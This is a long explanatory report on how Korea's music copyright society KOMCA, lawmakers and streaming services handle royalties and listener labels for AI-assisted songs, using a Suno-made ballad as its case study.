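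The rule is so broad that a writer who accepts one suggestion from a chord tool built into recording software becomes ineligible, just like someone who typed a single prompt and used whatever came out. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that AI vocals also disqualify a song. This is odd because KOMCA collects royalties for words and music and does not handle performers' rights. Two people could write a ballad at a piano without AI, have Suno sing it, and lose their songwriting royalties.

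Ordinary studio habits may also break the rule. Lee Si-ha told the hearing that younger composers at entertainment companies make demos with an AI voice resembling the singer they hope to sell to, and sometimes layer it under a real singer's recording. If the singer buys the song and records it in the usual way, listeners will never hear the AI voice. A 0% rule, read strictly, would still exclude the song, and few composers in that position probably declare their use of AI.

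### The rules of August 2026

KOMCA's board voted to replace the 0% rule on 28 July 2026, and the new rules took effect on 3 August. Announcing them a day later, Lee Si-ha said they were a first step and that members who create honestly should not lose out, according to 이 (Lee Ji-eun) of Newspim. A writer registering an AI-assisted song had to do the following:

- Say which parts of the song involved AI, which tools the writer used and how.
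- Describe the writer's own creative contribution.
- Confirm that the song did not come from a prompt alone.
- Confirm that a person made a "substantial and leading" contribution to the melody, lyrics, structure or arrangement.

KOMCA advised writers to keep project files from their recording software, revision histories, sheet music and logs of their prompts, but it did not demand any particular paperwork. If it had doubts about a song, before or after registration, it could ask for such evidence and send the song to a technical review or an internal panel. The writer then had 30 days to respond.

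A writer could meet the "substantial" requirement without meeting the "leading" one. Somebody who adds a strong bridge to a song that Suno otherwise composed has done something substantial but has hardly led the composition. "Leading" could also describe either the person who wrote most of the notes or the person who decided which notes to keep. Glorywave's argument depends on the second meaning, but copyright law mostly concerns the first.

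The board approved changes to members' contracts that would let KOMCA withhold royalties, reclaim money already paid and end the contract if a member made a false declaration. KOMCA also planned a later change that would allow a penalty of up to three times the amount wrongly received in deliberate or grossly negligent cases.

The threefold penalty matters because it can make lying unprofitable. Suppose a writer passes off one-click songs as human work and collects 10 million won. If KOMCA can only take that money back, a writer who gets caught ends up with the same royalties as one who told the truth, and a writer who doesn't get caught keeps everything, so the only risk in lying is losing the contract. If KOMCA can also charge 30 million won, lying is no longer profitable on average once the chance of getting caught reaches one in four.

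KOMCA opened registration before it could properly punish abuse, and it probably lacked the necessary powers in August. Cho Seong-nam, who runs its registration, told the October forum that the association wants to register writers who disclose AI and punish those who hide it. He added that the punishments require new contract terms, a vote of the general assembly and the culture ministry's approval.

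It withdrew the rules after 22 days because lawmakers and the ministry wanted wider public discussion first. It then went back to holding every declared song.

### What the August rules would have paid for this song

SBS reports how KOMCA meant to divide the money in August. If people contributed 51% or more of the creative work, they would in principle receive the full royalties. If a person wrote the lyrics and AI composed the music, KOMCA would pay only for the lyrics, and it would pay nothing for a fully AI-generated song.

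The duo's lyrics would have earned royalties under either of the first two provisions. Lee Si-ha says the music world accepts that people wrote them, and that if people did, paying for them would be the association's proper job. How much more the duo would have received depends on who gets credit for the melody and, to a smaller extent, the arrangement.

For every 1,000,000 won of streaming revenue, 105,000 won is set aside for authors. The table uses KOMCA's usual split among lyricist, composer and arranger, on the assumption that the AI's share does not pass to the humans.

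| Who gets credit for the music | What KOMCA would pay for | Royalties for the duo |
|---|---|---|
| Suno for melody and arrangement | Lyrics | 43,750 won |
| Suno for melody, the duo for arrangement | Lyrics and arrangement | 61,250 won |
| The duo for melody, Suno for arrangement | Lyrics and melody | 87,500 won |
| The duo for both | Everything | 105,000 won |

Lee Si-ha says the money is staying with Melon for now, a pun on the project's name, which comes from the Korean verb for "stay".

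The table treats each role separately, but the 51% threshold could also apply to the song as a whole. If KOMCA weighted the roles as it does when it pays royalties, human lyrics alone would count for about 42% of the song. The duo would then need nine more percentage points from the music, or roughly a sixth of the melody and arrangement combined, to collect all the royalties. If each role were judged separately, they would need to have written more than half of the melody to earn a composer's royalty. KOMCA seems to have intended something closer to judging each role separately, because its provision for human lyrics with AI music stops a lyricist from collecting royalties for a tune that Suno generated.

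The duo could count on 43,750 won based on the known facts, but would have to argue for the rest. KOMCA's form would have required them to declare that the melody began with Suno. They could then have argued that their rewriting was substantial, and that they led the composition because they decided what to keep. The strength of that argument would depend on the evidence in their project files. The first line of the table seems the safest guess without those files, but a thorough rewrite of Suno's tune would justify the third or fourth.

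A 51% threshold also fits poorly with copyright law, which protects whatever part a person created. A composer who wrote 51% of a melody would collect the full 43,750 won for it, including money for notes that nobody owns, while one who wrote 49% would get nothing, even for notes that may well be protected. Paying in proportion would be fairer in both cases, but KOMCA would then have to measure every contribution instead of only deciding whether a song meets the threshold.

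The case for registration seems hardest to rebut when a person wrote the lyrics. KOMCA already divides royalties between words and music, so it could pay the lyricist without estimating the AI's share of the tune. It would still have to trust that a person wrote the words.

### Rules in other countries

KOMCA studied how collecting societies in Japan, the United States, Canada and Germany treat AI, and presented the results at the November hearing. It found that they exclude fully AI-generated music but register songs to which people contributed creatively. 스포츠월드 names ASCAP and BMI in the United States, JASRAC in Japan and GEMA in Germany as societies that work this way, and TenAsia (텐아시아) adds Canada's SOCAN.

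These accounts rely heavily on KOMCA, which wants to change its own policy and so has a reason to stress foreign examples that support the change. But a separate report in the business daily 이데일리, *美·英·獨은 인간 창작분 인정… 허위 등록 땐 삭제·지급금 환수* (2026), is consistent with them. It says the major foreign societies rely on writers to declare their use of AI and vouch for what they declare. It adds that societies in the United States, Britain and Germany recognize the part that people created, and that false entries can lead to deletion and repayment.

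KOMCA's 0% rule is therefore unusually strict, though its August rules may have been more generous than most. Societies that register songs with human input can pay very different amounts for them. A society that recognizes only the human part would pay Glorywave for the lyrics and for whatever the duo could show they had composed. Under the August rules, KOMCA would, at least in principle, have paid in full once the human share reached 51%. Foreign practice supports paying the duo something, but gives less support for paying them for Suno's share of the melody.

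KOMCA's registrations reach more than 110 countries through agreements with other societies, so a Korean song that it refuses to register also loses the usual route to foreign royalties.

Some musicians fear that registering AI-assisted songs means accepting what companies did when they trained AI on their work. The foreign societies treat these as separate issues. GEMA registers songs with human creative input while suing AI companies for infringement. 沈 (2025), in *研析 CISAC與音樂著作權集管團體就生成式 AI發布之聲明及指引*, an article in the Taiwanese intellectual property office's monthly, reports that ASCAP, GEMA, SOCAN and others have called for AI developers to get permission and pay for training. KOMCA makes the same demand and is negotiating with Suno over payment.

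### What KOMCA's members said

Before the hearing on 30 November, KOMCA surveyed 572 of its members. Of these, 46.9% had used AI in making music, 26.3% had not but were thinking of it, and 81.5% wanted standards soon for registering AI-assisted songs. Respondents could give more than one answer when asked what KOMCA should register and what worried them.

| Question | Answer | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
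| What should KOMCA manage? | Songs that people wrote and composed with AI as an aid | 339 | 59.3% |
| | Only the human part of songs that mix human and AI work | 268 | 46.9% |
| | No songs that used AI | 163 | 28.5% |
| | Fully AI-generated songs too | 133 | 23.3% |
| What worries you about registration? | People falsely registering fully AI-generated songs | 452 | 79.0% |
| | Difficulty of checking whether a song used AI | 432 | 75.5% |
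| | A fall in the value of human creation | 395 | 69.1% |
| | Smaller payments to existing members | 228 | 39.9% |

In addition, 86% wanted penalties for passing off AI-generated songs as human work, such as repayment, fines or the end of the member's contract.

The headline figures don't show how many creators like AI or want KOMCA to pay for AI-assisted songs. A subheading in 고's article describes seven in ten creators as positive about AI, but the question was about use, and people may use a tool they dislike. One K-pop composer at the hearing said that colleagues think AI produces A-grade songs but never the S-grade ones that sell. The composer doesn't use AI but studies it for fear of falling behind. The 81.5% who want standards soon could include members who would ban all AI-assisted songs.

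Support is even weaker for songs like Meomuru's. The most popular option was for songs that people both wrote and composed, with AI as an aid. Suno supplied the first melody of "The Adult I Dreamed Of", so the second option, paying only for the human part, fits it better. Fewer than half of the respondents (47%) chose that option. Some of the 133 who would accept even fully AI-generated songs may support it without having ticked it, and counting all of them as extra supporters would bring the total to 401, or 70%. True support is therefore between those two percentages.

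The 572 respondents are less than 1% of KOMCA's members. If KOMCA had picked them at random, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way, which is small enough for most purposes. The greater risk is that the members who answered a survey before a hearing on AI felt more strongly about it than the rest. All the respondents also belong to KOMCA and have their own royalties at stake. The survey doesn't measure the views of singers, session musicians and listeners, who might answer quite differently.

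The hearing drew about 200 members, and registration filled within half an hour. GEMA's chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, sent a video message welcoming KOMCA's efforts. Members asked how KOMCA would verify human contributions and whether it would re-examine songs already in its catalogue.

One writer of songs for older audiences described a trade that flourishes under the present rules, in which sellers approach middle-aged and older singers who need new material and don't know how registration works. The sellers charge a fee for a song made with AI and offer to register the copyright in the singer's name. The singer could then face a demand for repayment. Clear rules would help such singers recognize a bad offer, although a dishonest seller has no more reason to follow the August rules than the 0% rule.

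### The revision before the members' vote

KOMCA is now preparing another version. Lee Si-ha told Korea JoongAng Daily on 1 December that writers would have to disclose AI if it accounted for 50% or more of the work on the lyrics, the composition or the arrangement. They would also have to accept penalties and repayment if they gave false information. KOMCA plans to check randomly selected songs every month. Lee called the 50% figure "a symbolic benchmark", since no tool can distinguish a 51% share from a 49% one.

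The proposal would require less disclosure than the August rules, under which a writer had to declare every part that involved AI. A composer who took 40% of a melody from Suno would have nothing to disclose. Neither would a writer who used a chord tool or an AI voice on a demo, and the rules would probably be closer to how members work. KOMCA would also know less about its own catalogue than Lee Si-ha's talk of bringing AI into the open might suggest.

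The new threshold could also bring back part of the problem it is meant to solve. KOMCA had not published the full proposal by the end of November, but SBS expected it to keep the main principle from August, that people earn royalties where they took the leading part. If KOMCA also keeps the 51% rule for payment, a composer who has to disclose AI on a melody will usually not qualify for the composer's royalty. That composer would lose 43,750 won in every 1,000,000 by disclosing, but could keep it by staying silent unless KOMCA found out. Fewer songs would give their composers a reason to lie, but Glorywave's might be among them.

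KOMCA could avoid this by paying for the human part of a disclosed song, even when that part is small. Lee Si-ha has suggested, as a personal idea, that writers of AI-assisted songs leave perhaps 10% of their royalties with the association, because the AI learned from other writers' work. That would be a much smaller penalty for disclosing AI use than the present one, but it would be hard to justify for a lyric that a person wrote without AI.

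KOMCA and the independent lawmaker Choi Hyuck-jin scheduled another forum for Friday 4 December. KOMCA also plans to send the culture ministry a report on what members said at the hearing. All of its roughly 65,000 members can vote on the changes at the general assembly in February 2027. If they approve, the penalties will still need the ministry's consent. The ministry asked for more public discussion when KOMCA last tried to change the rules.

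## The case for withholding royalties until there is wider agreement

KOMCA's August rules met opposition from a lawmaker within a week. Kim Jae-won, a National Assembly member from the Rebuilding Korea Party who once performed as the singer Lia, was due to host a forum on AI music, organised by KOMCA, on 10 August. On 4 August KOMCA announced that its new rules were already in force, which settled a question the forum was meant to discuss. Kim Jae-won cancelled the forum and instead held a press conference against the rules on 10 August, according to the daily Kyunghyang Shinmun.

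The culture ministry followed with an official letter on 18 August. Choi reports in *Music copyright group backtracks on AI-assisted song registration rule* that the ministry wanted the cultural sector to first discuss more broadly what qualifies as a copyrightable work and how far rights in AI-assisted music should extend. On 25 August, KOMCA's board revoked the rules and the related changes to members' contracts. The association said it would keep using its existing powers to look for false declarations.

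In March the state auditor warned KOMCA that holding back every declared song might conflict with official guidance, which recognizes copyright in the parts of a song made by humans. In August the ministry, which had helped write that guidance, objected when KOMCA began accepting some of those songs. The two positions are compatible if the ministry accepts the principle but doesn't want KOMCA to work out the details alone.

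### Who should decide

Kim Jae-won objected mainly to the procedure. There was no legal rule or public agreement on how much of an AI's output can count as a work, or how to judge a person's contribution to it. KOMCA had decided both questions in practice through an internal rule and presented the result to the press as settled. She thought it a bad precedent for the Assembly and the government to follow KOMCA's lead.

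Her argument is stronger because few Korean songwriters can do without KOMCA. The courts have also ruled against the association before for replacing an official standard with one of its own. *문체부의 한국음악저작권협회(KOMCA)에 대한 과징금부과 정당성 입증* (2025), a case note by the law firm Shin & Kim (법무법인 세종), describes KOMCA's contracts with a traditional-music broadcaster and 38 operators of television channels. The approved fee formula contained a "management ratio", the share of the music used that KOMCA actually manages. KOMCA left the ratio out or substituted a "trust ratio" that it had invented, and so collected more than the approved amount. The ministry fined it, and the Supreme Court let the fine stand. The firm represented the ministry, so the note gives the winning side's account, but the outcome is clear.

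That case does not show that KOMCA exceeded its powers in August. The law requires KOMCA to get the ministry's approval for the fees it charges, but the August dispute was mostly about which songs it would accept. According to Choi, the ministry's letter ​requested discussion and did not accuse KOMCA of breaking the law.

As late as March 2026, KOMCA itself defended its hold by pointing to the lack of a legal standard, Hankyung's business magazine reports. There was still no standard in August, but KOMCA said it changed course because AI had spread so quickly among musicians that it needed some way to manage the songs.

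The procedural objection, that one association should not settle what counts as authorship, applies equally to withholding royalties. KOMCA also adopted the 0% rule by itself, and that rule also decides who gets paid.

Kim Jae-won could reply that withholding royalties is easier to undo than paying them. KOMCA can pay a songwriter late, but it may never recover money from someone who has spent it. This seems the best reason for making non-payment the default, though it holds only if somebody keeps the money safe in the meantime.

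### The vague test and the value of human work

The Segye Ilbo reported a day after the withdrawal that the wording of the rules had caused more trouble. KOMCA required a "substantial and leading" human contribution. Critics asked whether someone who revises a prompt, or edits and selects parts of the result, has created anything when AI supplied much of the melody, harmony, lyrics and arrangement.

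Suppose a woman writes forty prompts for one song, revising each after hearing the last result, and keeps the fortieth version unchanged. She made every decision but didn't write any of the notes herself. One reviewer might call her contribution substantial and leading, while another might reject the song because prompts are usually only instructions. Songwriters could not know in advance which view their reviewer would take.

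Copyright law has vague tests too, and "creative" is hardly more precise than "substantial". But the judges who apply them give reasons, and a higher court can correct them. A collecting society's internal panel is a poor substitute for the courts, especially when they have not yet ruled on the question.

Kim Jae-won's wider worry is a future in which music no longer needs a human contribution and the human role loses its worth. She told SBS in November that listeners tell themselves a song is good and they should simply enjoy it, and she wondered whether they had considered that future. Many songwriters share her concern. In KOMCA's November survey, far more members worried about the value of human creation than about smaller payments.

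Royalties pay songwriters for their work and also give people a reason to learn the craft. If a week of revising Suno's drafts earns the same as months of composing, young songwriters have less reason to learn to compose. Lee Yong-seok and Choi Sung-hyuk had spent more than a decade writing ballads before they made this one, and that experience presumably taught them which of Suno's passages to keep. A beginner who starts with Suno may never develop the same judgement.

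But withholding royalties is a strange way to defend human creation in the case of this song. Meomuru's makers lose their income from the lyrics, which people wrote, but keep their larger income from the partly AI-generated recording.

### The two National Assembly forums

The ministry, Kim Jae-won's office and a committee of six music organisations held the first public forum on 22 September. *Korea moves to establish ground rules for AI-created music* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the panel included people from music publishing, streaming, AI detection and universities. The six organisations represent record companies, performers and entertainment producers as well as songwriters, according to 양 of the news agency Newspim. KOMCA had written its August rules largely for songwriters, so the forum at least met the demand for a wider group.

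The panellists agreed that the use of AI alone cannot determine whether a song is registered or its writers are paid, the Segye Ilbo reports. Park Tae-yong, who teaches at Seokyeong University, wanted agreement first on how to measure each creator's contribution and what evidence to accept. Lee Jong-pil, who runs the music technology company Neutune, attended the forum and wrote in an ETNews column that everyone had strikingly similar concerns but disagreed about which problem to tackle first. He suggested checking the use of AI separately for the lyrics, melody, vocals and instruments, because a single judgment on the whole song would miss too much.

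Kim Jae-won hosted the second forum, on how to divide the money, with Bae Hyun-jin of the People Power Party on 27 October. Kim Hyun-sook, the digital intellectual property researcher, argued that songwriters' percentages were only part of the problem. Newspim reports that she wanted separate answers on whether a right exists, who manages it, and how to collect and share the payments, for both copyright and neighbouring rights. The music director Park Sung-il warned that people who pass off AI output as their own could destroy trust in how the market shares income.

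By then Kim Jae-won sounded much closer to KOMCA. She said that what matters is whether a person was the creator, not whether they used AI, and that it was time to find specific answers. That principle is close to the August rules. Her objection to KOMCA's procedure still stands, but the participants no longer seem to disagree about whether an AI-assisted song can ever qualify.

It is less clear how much agreement would be enough. In August Kim Jae-won complained that there was no legislative conclusion, yet the ministry has since said it is not considering amending the Copyright Act for AI music. Lee Jae-jeong, who chairs the Assembly's culture committee, promised at the October forum to work on the rules so that the Assembly would not fall behind the technology. Nobody has set a date, so a temporary hold could last for years.

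### Whether registration takes money from other writers

According to the Segye Ilbo, critics of the August rules also argued that royalty funds are limited, so less will remain for human songwriters if writers register AI-assisted songs in large numbers.

Asia Business Daily explains that most Korean streaming services divide their income pro rata. They pool subscribers' payments and share them out according to each song's portion of all plays, so a song can lose income without losing listeners. Suppose people play human-written songs 900 million times a month, and then AI-assisted songs add another 100 million plays. If the service's revenue stays the same, the human-written songs earn 90% of what they did before.

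If a service takes in 7 billion won in a month, the authors' share at the usual rate of 10.5% is 735 million won. Before KOMCA registers the AI-assisted songs, the service might keep their part of that share or divide it among the writers of registered songs. To help show whether registration matters, the table shows what all the other writers would earn together, assuming that registration brings full royalties.

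| AI-assisted songs' share of plays | Before registration, if the service keeps their part | Before registration, if other writers receive their part | After registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 720 million won | 735 million won | 720 million won |
| 10% | 662 million won | 735 million won | 662 million won |
| 30% | 515 million won | 735 million won | 515 million won |

Registering the new songs hurts other writers only if those writers would otherwise receive the withheld royalties. In that case, they would lose about 220 million won a month if the new songs made up 30% of plays. If the service would keep the royalties instead, registration costs the other writers nothing. They have already lost that income because listeners are playing the new songs, and KOMCA's decision only determines whether it goes to the service or to the new songs' writers.

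The first arrangement looks much more likely in Korea. According to Shin & Kim's case note, a collecting society may charge users, including streaming services, only for works that it manages. If KOMCA manages 90% of the music people play, it should collect only for that 90%, and so have no money from the other 10% to distribute to its members. The court case concerned broadcasters, but the same principle should be easier to apply to streaming services, which count every play. Lee Si-ha's remark that Meomuru's money is staying with Melon is consistent with this, but it is unconfirmed, and Melon's accounts would settle the matter.

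There may be exceptions. Asia Business Daily mentions a dispute over about 100 billion won in "residual usage fees" from YouTube, which KOMCA and a smaller songwriters' association have taken to court and to the competition regulator. These fees are presumably royalties that nobody has claimed. If associations share them among their members, an unregistered AI-assisted song brings other writers some money, which they would lose when the song was registered.

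Registration could also hurt other writers indirectly by encouraging people to make more AI-assisted songs. The incentive would be modest for someone like Glorywave, which seems to own its recording and would earn about 22% more if KOMCA accepted the whole song. It would be much stronger for a composer who uses Suno to write for other people's records, because that composer receives only the authors' share and would earn no royalties without registration.

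Much of the alarm is about the number of AI-assisted songs. An SBS reporter who had never composed anything used Suno to make ten songs within a couple of minutes, and the broadcaster says one foreign platform receives more than 90,000 AI-assisted tracks a day. Kim Ki-chang, of the Federation of Korean Music Performers, told SBS that with so many tracks, human songs inevitably lose their chance of a prominent place on streaming services.

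Mass-produced tracks reduce other writers' royalties from a pro rata pool only when they get plays, for instance by filling recommendations and playlists, no matter how many such tracks there are. KOMCA's August rules would have excluded the one-click tracks among them anyway, as long as KOMCA could recognize them.

"The Adult I Dreamed Of" almost certainly took more income from other songwriters than thousands of unheard tracks did, because it spent two weeks at No. 1. But listeners chose it, and any other hit would have taken income in the same way. Even if it accounted for one in every 200 plays on Melon, an illustrative guess, everyone else's songs would lose only 0.5% of the royalty pool, whether or not KOMCA registered the song.

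### What the growth in registrations shows

KOMCA's figures have strengthened the fear of mass registration. New song registrations rose by 29.3% in 2024 and by 53.8% in 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korean music creators embrace AI, but copyright rules struggle to catch up*. The newspaper reports that membership grew by only 13.4% in 2025, after 1.7% and 3.1% in the previous two years. But it also reports that KOMCA gained about 5,000 members, or roughly 8%, to reach 65,000. The 13.4% is therefore more likely to be the rise in the number of people joining.

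On either reading, the number of songs grew much faster than the number of songwriters. KOMCA registered about 200,000 new songs in 2025, so the previous year's total must have been around 131,000. The prolific writers whom the state auditor sampled had entered nearly 300 songs each. About 240 more writers like them, fewer than one in 250 of KOMCA's members, would account for the whole increase of about 70,000. It is hard to imagine many people writing 300 songs in a year without AI.

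Still, these totals don't show how the songs were written. A few publishers registering old catalogues, or members catching up on late paperwork, could produce a similar jump. Registrations were already growing quickly in 2024. To find out how much of the rise came from AI, KOMCA would need to check which accounts added the most songs in 2025 and when those songs were written.

If AI does explain most of the rise, the figures would weaken the case for the hold, because most of the year's growth would have come from people who made false declarations while the 0% rule was in force. That would be a good reason to check suspicious accounts, but a poor one to keep refusing songs whose writers tell the truth.

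### What waiting costs

An unnamed person in the music industry told the Kyunghyang Shinmun in August that some issues, such as how to divide royalties, did need public agreement. The person also feared that AI-made music would replace human music. If the lack of a law became a reason to do nothing, the people who contributed to AI-assisted songs might lose their rights as well.

KOMCA's members will not vote on new rules until February 2027, six months after the board withdrew the old ones. "The Adult I Dreamed Of" will probably have earned a large part of its lifetime streaming income by then. It is unclear whether Lee and Choi could claim royalties for those months if KOMCA registered the song later.

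An escrow account would make the delay easier to defend. Melon, or a body the ministry trusts, could set aside the authors' share for every declared song and pay it out once there were rules. KOMCA could not easily do this itself, because it isn't allowed to charge for songs it doesn't manage. Kim Jae-won's supporters could then take the time they want, and the songwriters would lose only the use of the money in the meantime.

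The case for waiting is fairly good for Meomuru's tune, because nobody outside the duo knows how much of it they rewrote and no court has said how much rewriting would be enough. The case is weak for the lyrics, because paying for words that people wrote raises no new question of authorship. KOMCA would have to take Lee and Choi's word that they wrote the lyrics, but it already does the same for every lyricist whose songs it accepts.

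## The case for telling listeners when a song uses AI

A Melon user who played "The Adult I Dreamed Of" from the Top 100 saw no sign that the voice was AI-generated. Lee Yong-seok and Choi Sung-hyuk had credited Suno with the voice in the album description. 오마이뉴스 (OhmyNews), an online newspaper, notes that Melon users learn about AI use only if they read such descriptions closely, and connects this with the betrayal some fans felt when they found out late.

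*수노 AI곡 'The Adult I Dreamed Of', 멜론 3위인데 AI 표기는 없다* (송, 2026), an article on the news site Wikitree, retells a Korean business daily's story about an office worker in their forties who liked the song enough to look up what else the singer had recorded, and was shocked to learn that AI had made the song. Many comments on streaming services were similar.

Lee and Choi did not hide Suno's role. Besides the album note, Meomuru's YouTube channel describes AI as a modern instrument and a creative partner. The complaint is mostly about where the information appears, which the streaming services decide.

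### What Melon accepts and what it shows

Melon, Genie Music and FLO screen out tracks made only from prompts before release, but put no AI label on the songs that pass. The Korea Times reports that Melon said in November it could not decide by itself which songs count as AI music, and would announce a policy once there was an agreed standard.

Melon doesn't appear to have announced one since. KOMCA's chairman, Lee Si-ha, told members on 30 November that he had suggested AI labels to the music platforms, according to OhmyNews. KOMCA also plans talks with the platforms and the government, TenAsia reports.

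Melon could show listeners what a song's makers have told it about their use of AI without first defining "AI music". A line on the player reading "Vocals: Suno" would not require Melon to judge how creative the song is. Melon's position has some merit, because a label for "AI music" does need a definition, and different definitions across services would confuse people. But Melon already makes one such judgment when it rejects prompt-only tracks.

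Another defence, from an unnamed industry figure quoted by 송, is that platforms can hardly impose labels while people still disagree about copyright in AI music. But labelling and copyright are separate questions. Nobody disputes that Suno generated the voice, even though a court may need years to decide who owns Meomuru's melody.

The Korea Popmusic Industry Association, which represents record labels and distributors, is working on a standard for AI music. *대음협 ‘AI 음악 정책 수립 3대 원칙’ 발표* (차, 2026) reports that the association published three principles on 24 November, based on a September survey of 20 member companies. The association wants to separate tracks simply generated by AI from AI-assisted ones, and to require disclosure for the generated tracks. It promised a detailed policy by the end of the year.

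If the association keeps to that outline, the label will have little effect on Melon, because it would apply to tracks made with hardly any human work, most of which Melon already refuses. "The Adult I Dreamed Of", which has human-written lyrics and took a week to produce, would probably count as AI-assisted and stay unlabelled. The detailed policy could still add a lighter form of disclosure for such songs.

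### What the AI Basic Act requires

Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to mark AI-generated output. For this song, that duty almost certainly falls on Suno, not on Lee and Choi or Melon.

The marking rules are in Article 31. They apply to "AI business operators", meaning those who develop AI systems and those who use such systems to offer AI products or services. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* sets out what an operator must do:

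- Tell users in advance that a product or service runs on generative AI.
- Indicate that the output came from generative AI.
- Tell users clearly that an AI system produced any sounds, images or video that are "difficult to distinguish from reality".

The Act also covers activity abroad that affects users in Korea, so Suno cannot escape it by being an American company.

Under the science ministry's guidelines, these duties do not apply to people who use AI as a tool for work or creative purposes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?*. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* records that the ministry released a revised version of the guidelines on 27 January.

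*The AI Basic Act and the Content Industry* (March 2026), an interpretation of the act by the law firm Shin & Kim, uses an example from film. One company develops software that makes actors look younger, and a second sells this as a service to studios. In the firm's view, both companies must meet the transparency duties. The studio has no such duty because it only uses the service, and neither does the streaming platform that shows the film. For Meomuru's song, Suno corresponds to the software companies, Lee and Choi to the studio, and Melon to the platform.

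The firm cautions that the answer can vary with each company's role. In its closing remarks, it also uses broader language, counting content providers as operators if they use AI systems to offer generated audio or video. That could describe a service that composes songs on request, but it fits a duo releasing a finished recording much less well. The guidelines' exclusion of creative users also suggests that such a duo is not an operator.

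Suno's duty does little to inform someone listening on Melon. The guidelines call for a mark on the file itself when a user downloads a generated track. For audio, according to Shin & Kim, this can be either a short announcement at the start or a hidden mark, such as a watermark or metadata, combined with at least one notice to the person downloading it. A hidden mark isn't enough if the sound is hard to distinguish from reality, as could well be the case for a generated voice singing a ballad. Artistic works, however, may carry the notice in a way that doesn't spoil the enjoyment.

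The notice goes to the musician, who already knows that the song uses AI. Lee and Choi then edit the track in Cubase and export a new file. They would naturally cut a spoken announcement, and metadata can easily be lost on export. A watermark might survive, but listeners couldn't hear it. According to Shin & Kim, the law provides no basis for penalizing anyone other than an AI business operator when a mark disappears during distribution. Everyone involved could therefore obey the Act without any Melon user learning that the singer is artificial.

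Enforcement is also light for now. Fines can reach 30 million won, but the ministry has suspended them for at least a year. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act* adds that the ministry will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or national damage, which would not include an unlabeled ballad.

The National Assembly could require whoever publishes a track to disclose that it uses AI. It already has a bill that would require publishers of AI-made advertisements to label them. Without a similar law for music, streaming services can keep leaving disclosure to the people who upload songs, as 송 reports they do now.

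### Labels on other services

YouTube Music began adding AI labels on 14 October 2026, the day Meomuru's song was No. 3 on Melon. Tapping the label on the player page shows how AI was used. A second Wikitree article, drawing on YouTube's blog and help pages, says the label is for songs made mainly with generative AI, such as those with AI-generated composition and vocals.

YouTube's music partners can also declare how much AI a song contains. ETV Bharat's *YouTube Music Introduces Labels To Help Listeners Spot AI-Generated Songs* (2026) gives the choices:

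- "Fully Gen AI" means that AI made the whole song.
- "Partly Gen AI" means that an artist used some AI-made parts and added their own live performance.
- "No Gen AI" includes songs that use only pitch-correction tools such as Auto-Tune.

Declaring is optional, so YouTube also runs its own detection tools. A labelled song can still earn money.

In the first half of 2026, Spotify introduced AI credits, which show how a song's makers used AI. Since mid-September it has also put an "AI persona" badge on artist profiles that present a lifelike AI-made person. Spotify leaves those artists out of recommendations by default. The badge doesn't show how the music was made, so an entirely generated song with a landscape on its cover could avoid it.

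Apple Music plans to introduce a "Made With AI" label before the end of the year. It will rely on record labels and distributors to declare AI-generated material in the recording, composition, artwork or music video.

Deezer, a French service, tags AI music itself by looking for traces that music generators leave in the audio. In July it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. Deezer keeps these out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. It also withholds royalties for fraudulent plays, which it estimates at about 85% of all plays of AI music, 오마이뉴스 reports. By the end of 2026 it plans to let users hide AI music from search results. TIDAL labels recordings it judges fully AI-generated, lets listeners switch them off and pays no royalties on them.

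In July 2026, the American and international record industry associations, RIAA and IFPI, proposed two simple labels that would be as easy to see as the "Explicit" tag, according to 안 (2026), in *스포티파이 AI 음악에 'AI 생성' 표시 붙나…음악업계 투명성 요구*. "AI-generated" would cover songs in which AI produced a key element, such as the vocals or a main instrumental part. "AI-assisted" would cover songs made mainly by people who used AI somewhere in production. RIAA's chief executive, Mitch Glazier, said the aim was to let listeners make an informed choice, not to restrict AI. The proposal also serves the interests of RIAA's members, who compete with AI music for plays.

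### Which label the song would get

The schemes would treat "The Adult I Dreamed Of" quite differently.

| Scheme | What leads to a label | Likely result for the song |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube Music | AI did most of the work, for example the composition and vocals | A label, though the declared category is unclear |
| RIAA and IFPI proposal | AI made a key element of the recording | "AI-generated" |
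| Apple Music, planned | The supplier declares generated material | A label, if the supplier declares the vocals |
| Spotify's AI credits | The credits disclose AI's part in the song | A mention of AI vocals |
| Spotify's persona badge | The artist's profile shows a lifelike AI person | No badge, unless Meomuru's profile shows one |
| Deezer and TIDAL | The service judges the recording fully AI-generated | Unclear |
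| Korea Popmusic Industry Association's outline | Someone simply generated the track | Probably no label |
| Melon at present | Nothing | No label |

This song falls between two of YouTube's categories. It isn't "Fully Gen AI" in the ordinary sense, because people wrote the lyrics and revised the music. But ETV Bharat says "Partly Gen AI" requires the artist's own live performance, and no account of the recording mentions one. The composers may have sung the melody while working on it, but listeners don't hear that singing. Meomuru's November single does fit "Partly Gen AI", because it has human guitar, bass and backing vocals.

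"Partly" is closer if "song" includes the words and music, but "Fully" may be right if it means only the sound, because Suno seems to have generated both the voice and the instruments. YouTube could fix this by defining "Partly" to include human writing as well as human performance.

Deezer and TIDAL have a related problem. Detection tools analyze the audio, so they can't identify human-written lyrics when a generated voice sings them. Deezer might tag Meomuru's song as fully AI-generated even though its lyrics, the best-loved part, are human-written. The duo's editing might change the result, depending on the detection tool.

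KOMCA calls songs of this kind AI-assisted, which makes them sound mostly human, while the record industry would call this one AI-generated because of its voice. A listener who saw both labels on different services could reasonably think they referred to different songs. Naming the parts that AI made would avoid this confusion, and Spotify's credits and Apple's plans are partial steps towards that. It would also fit Lee Jong-pil's proposal to check each part of a song separately.

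A label also has to be where people will see it. 안 reports complaints that ordinary users struggle to find AI information in a credits menu. Melon's album descriptions have drawn much the same complaint.

### Whether listeners can tell without a label

In November 2025 Deezer and the polling company Ipsos published the results of a blind listening test with two AI-generated songs and one human song. Wikitree reports that 97% of participants failed to identify them correctly.

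Only 3% of participants identified all three songs correctly, which is worse than random guessing. Someone who tossed a coin for each song would get all three right 12.5% of the time. Someone who knew that exactly one song was human, and picked it at random, would be right a third of the time. Perhaps most participants mistook at least one AI song for a human one, or had a "don't know" option that counted as a failure.

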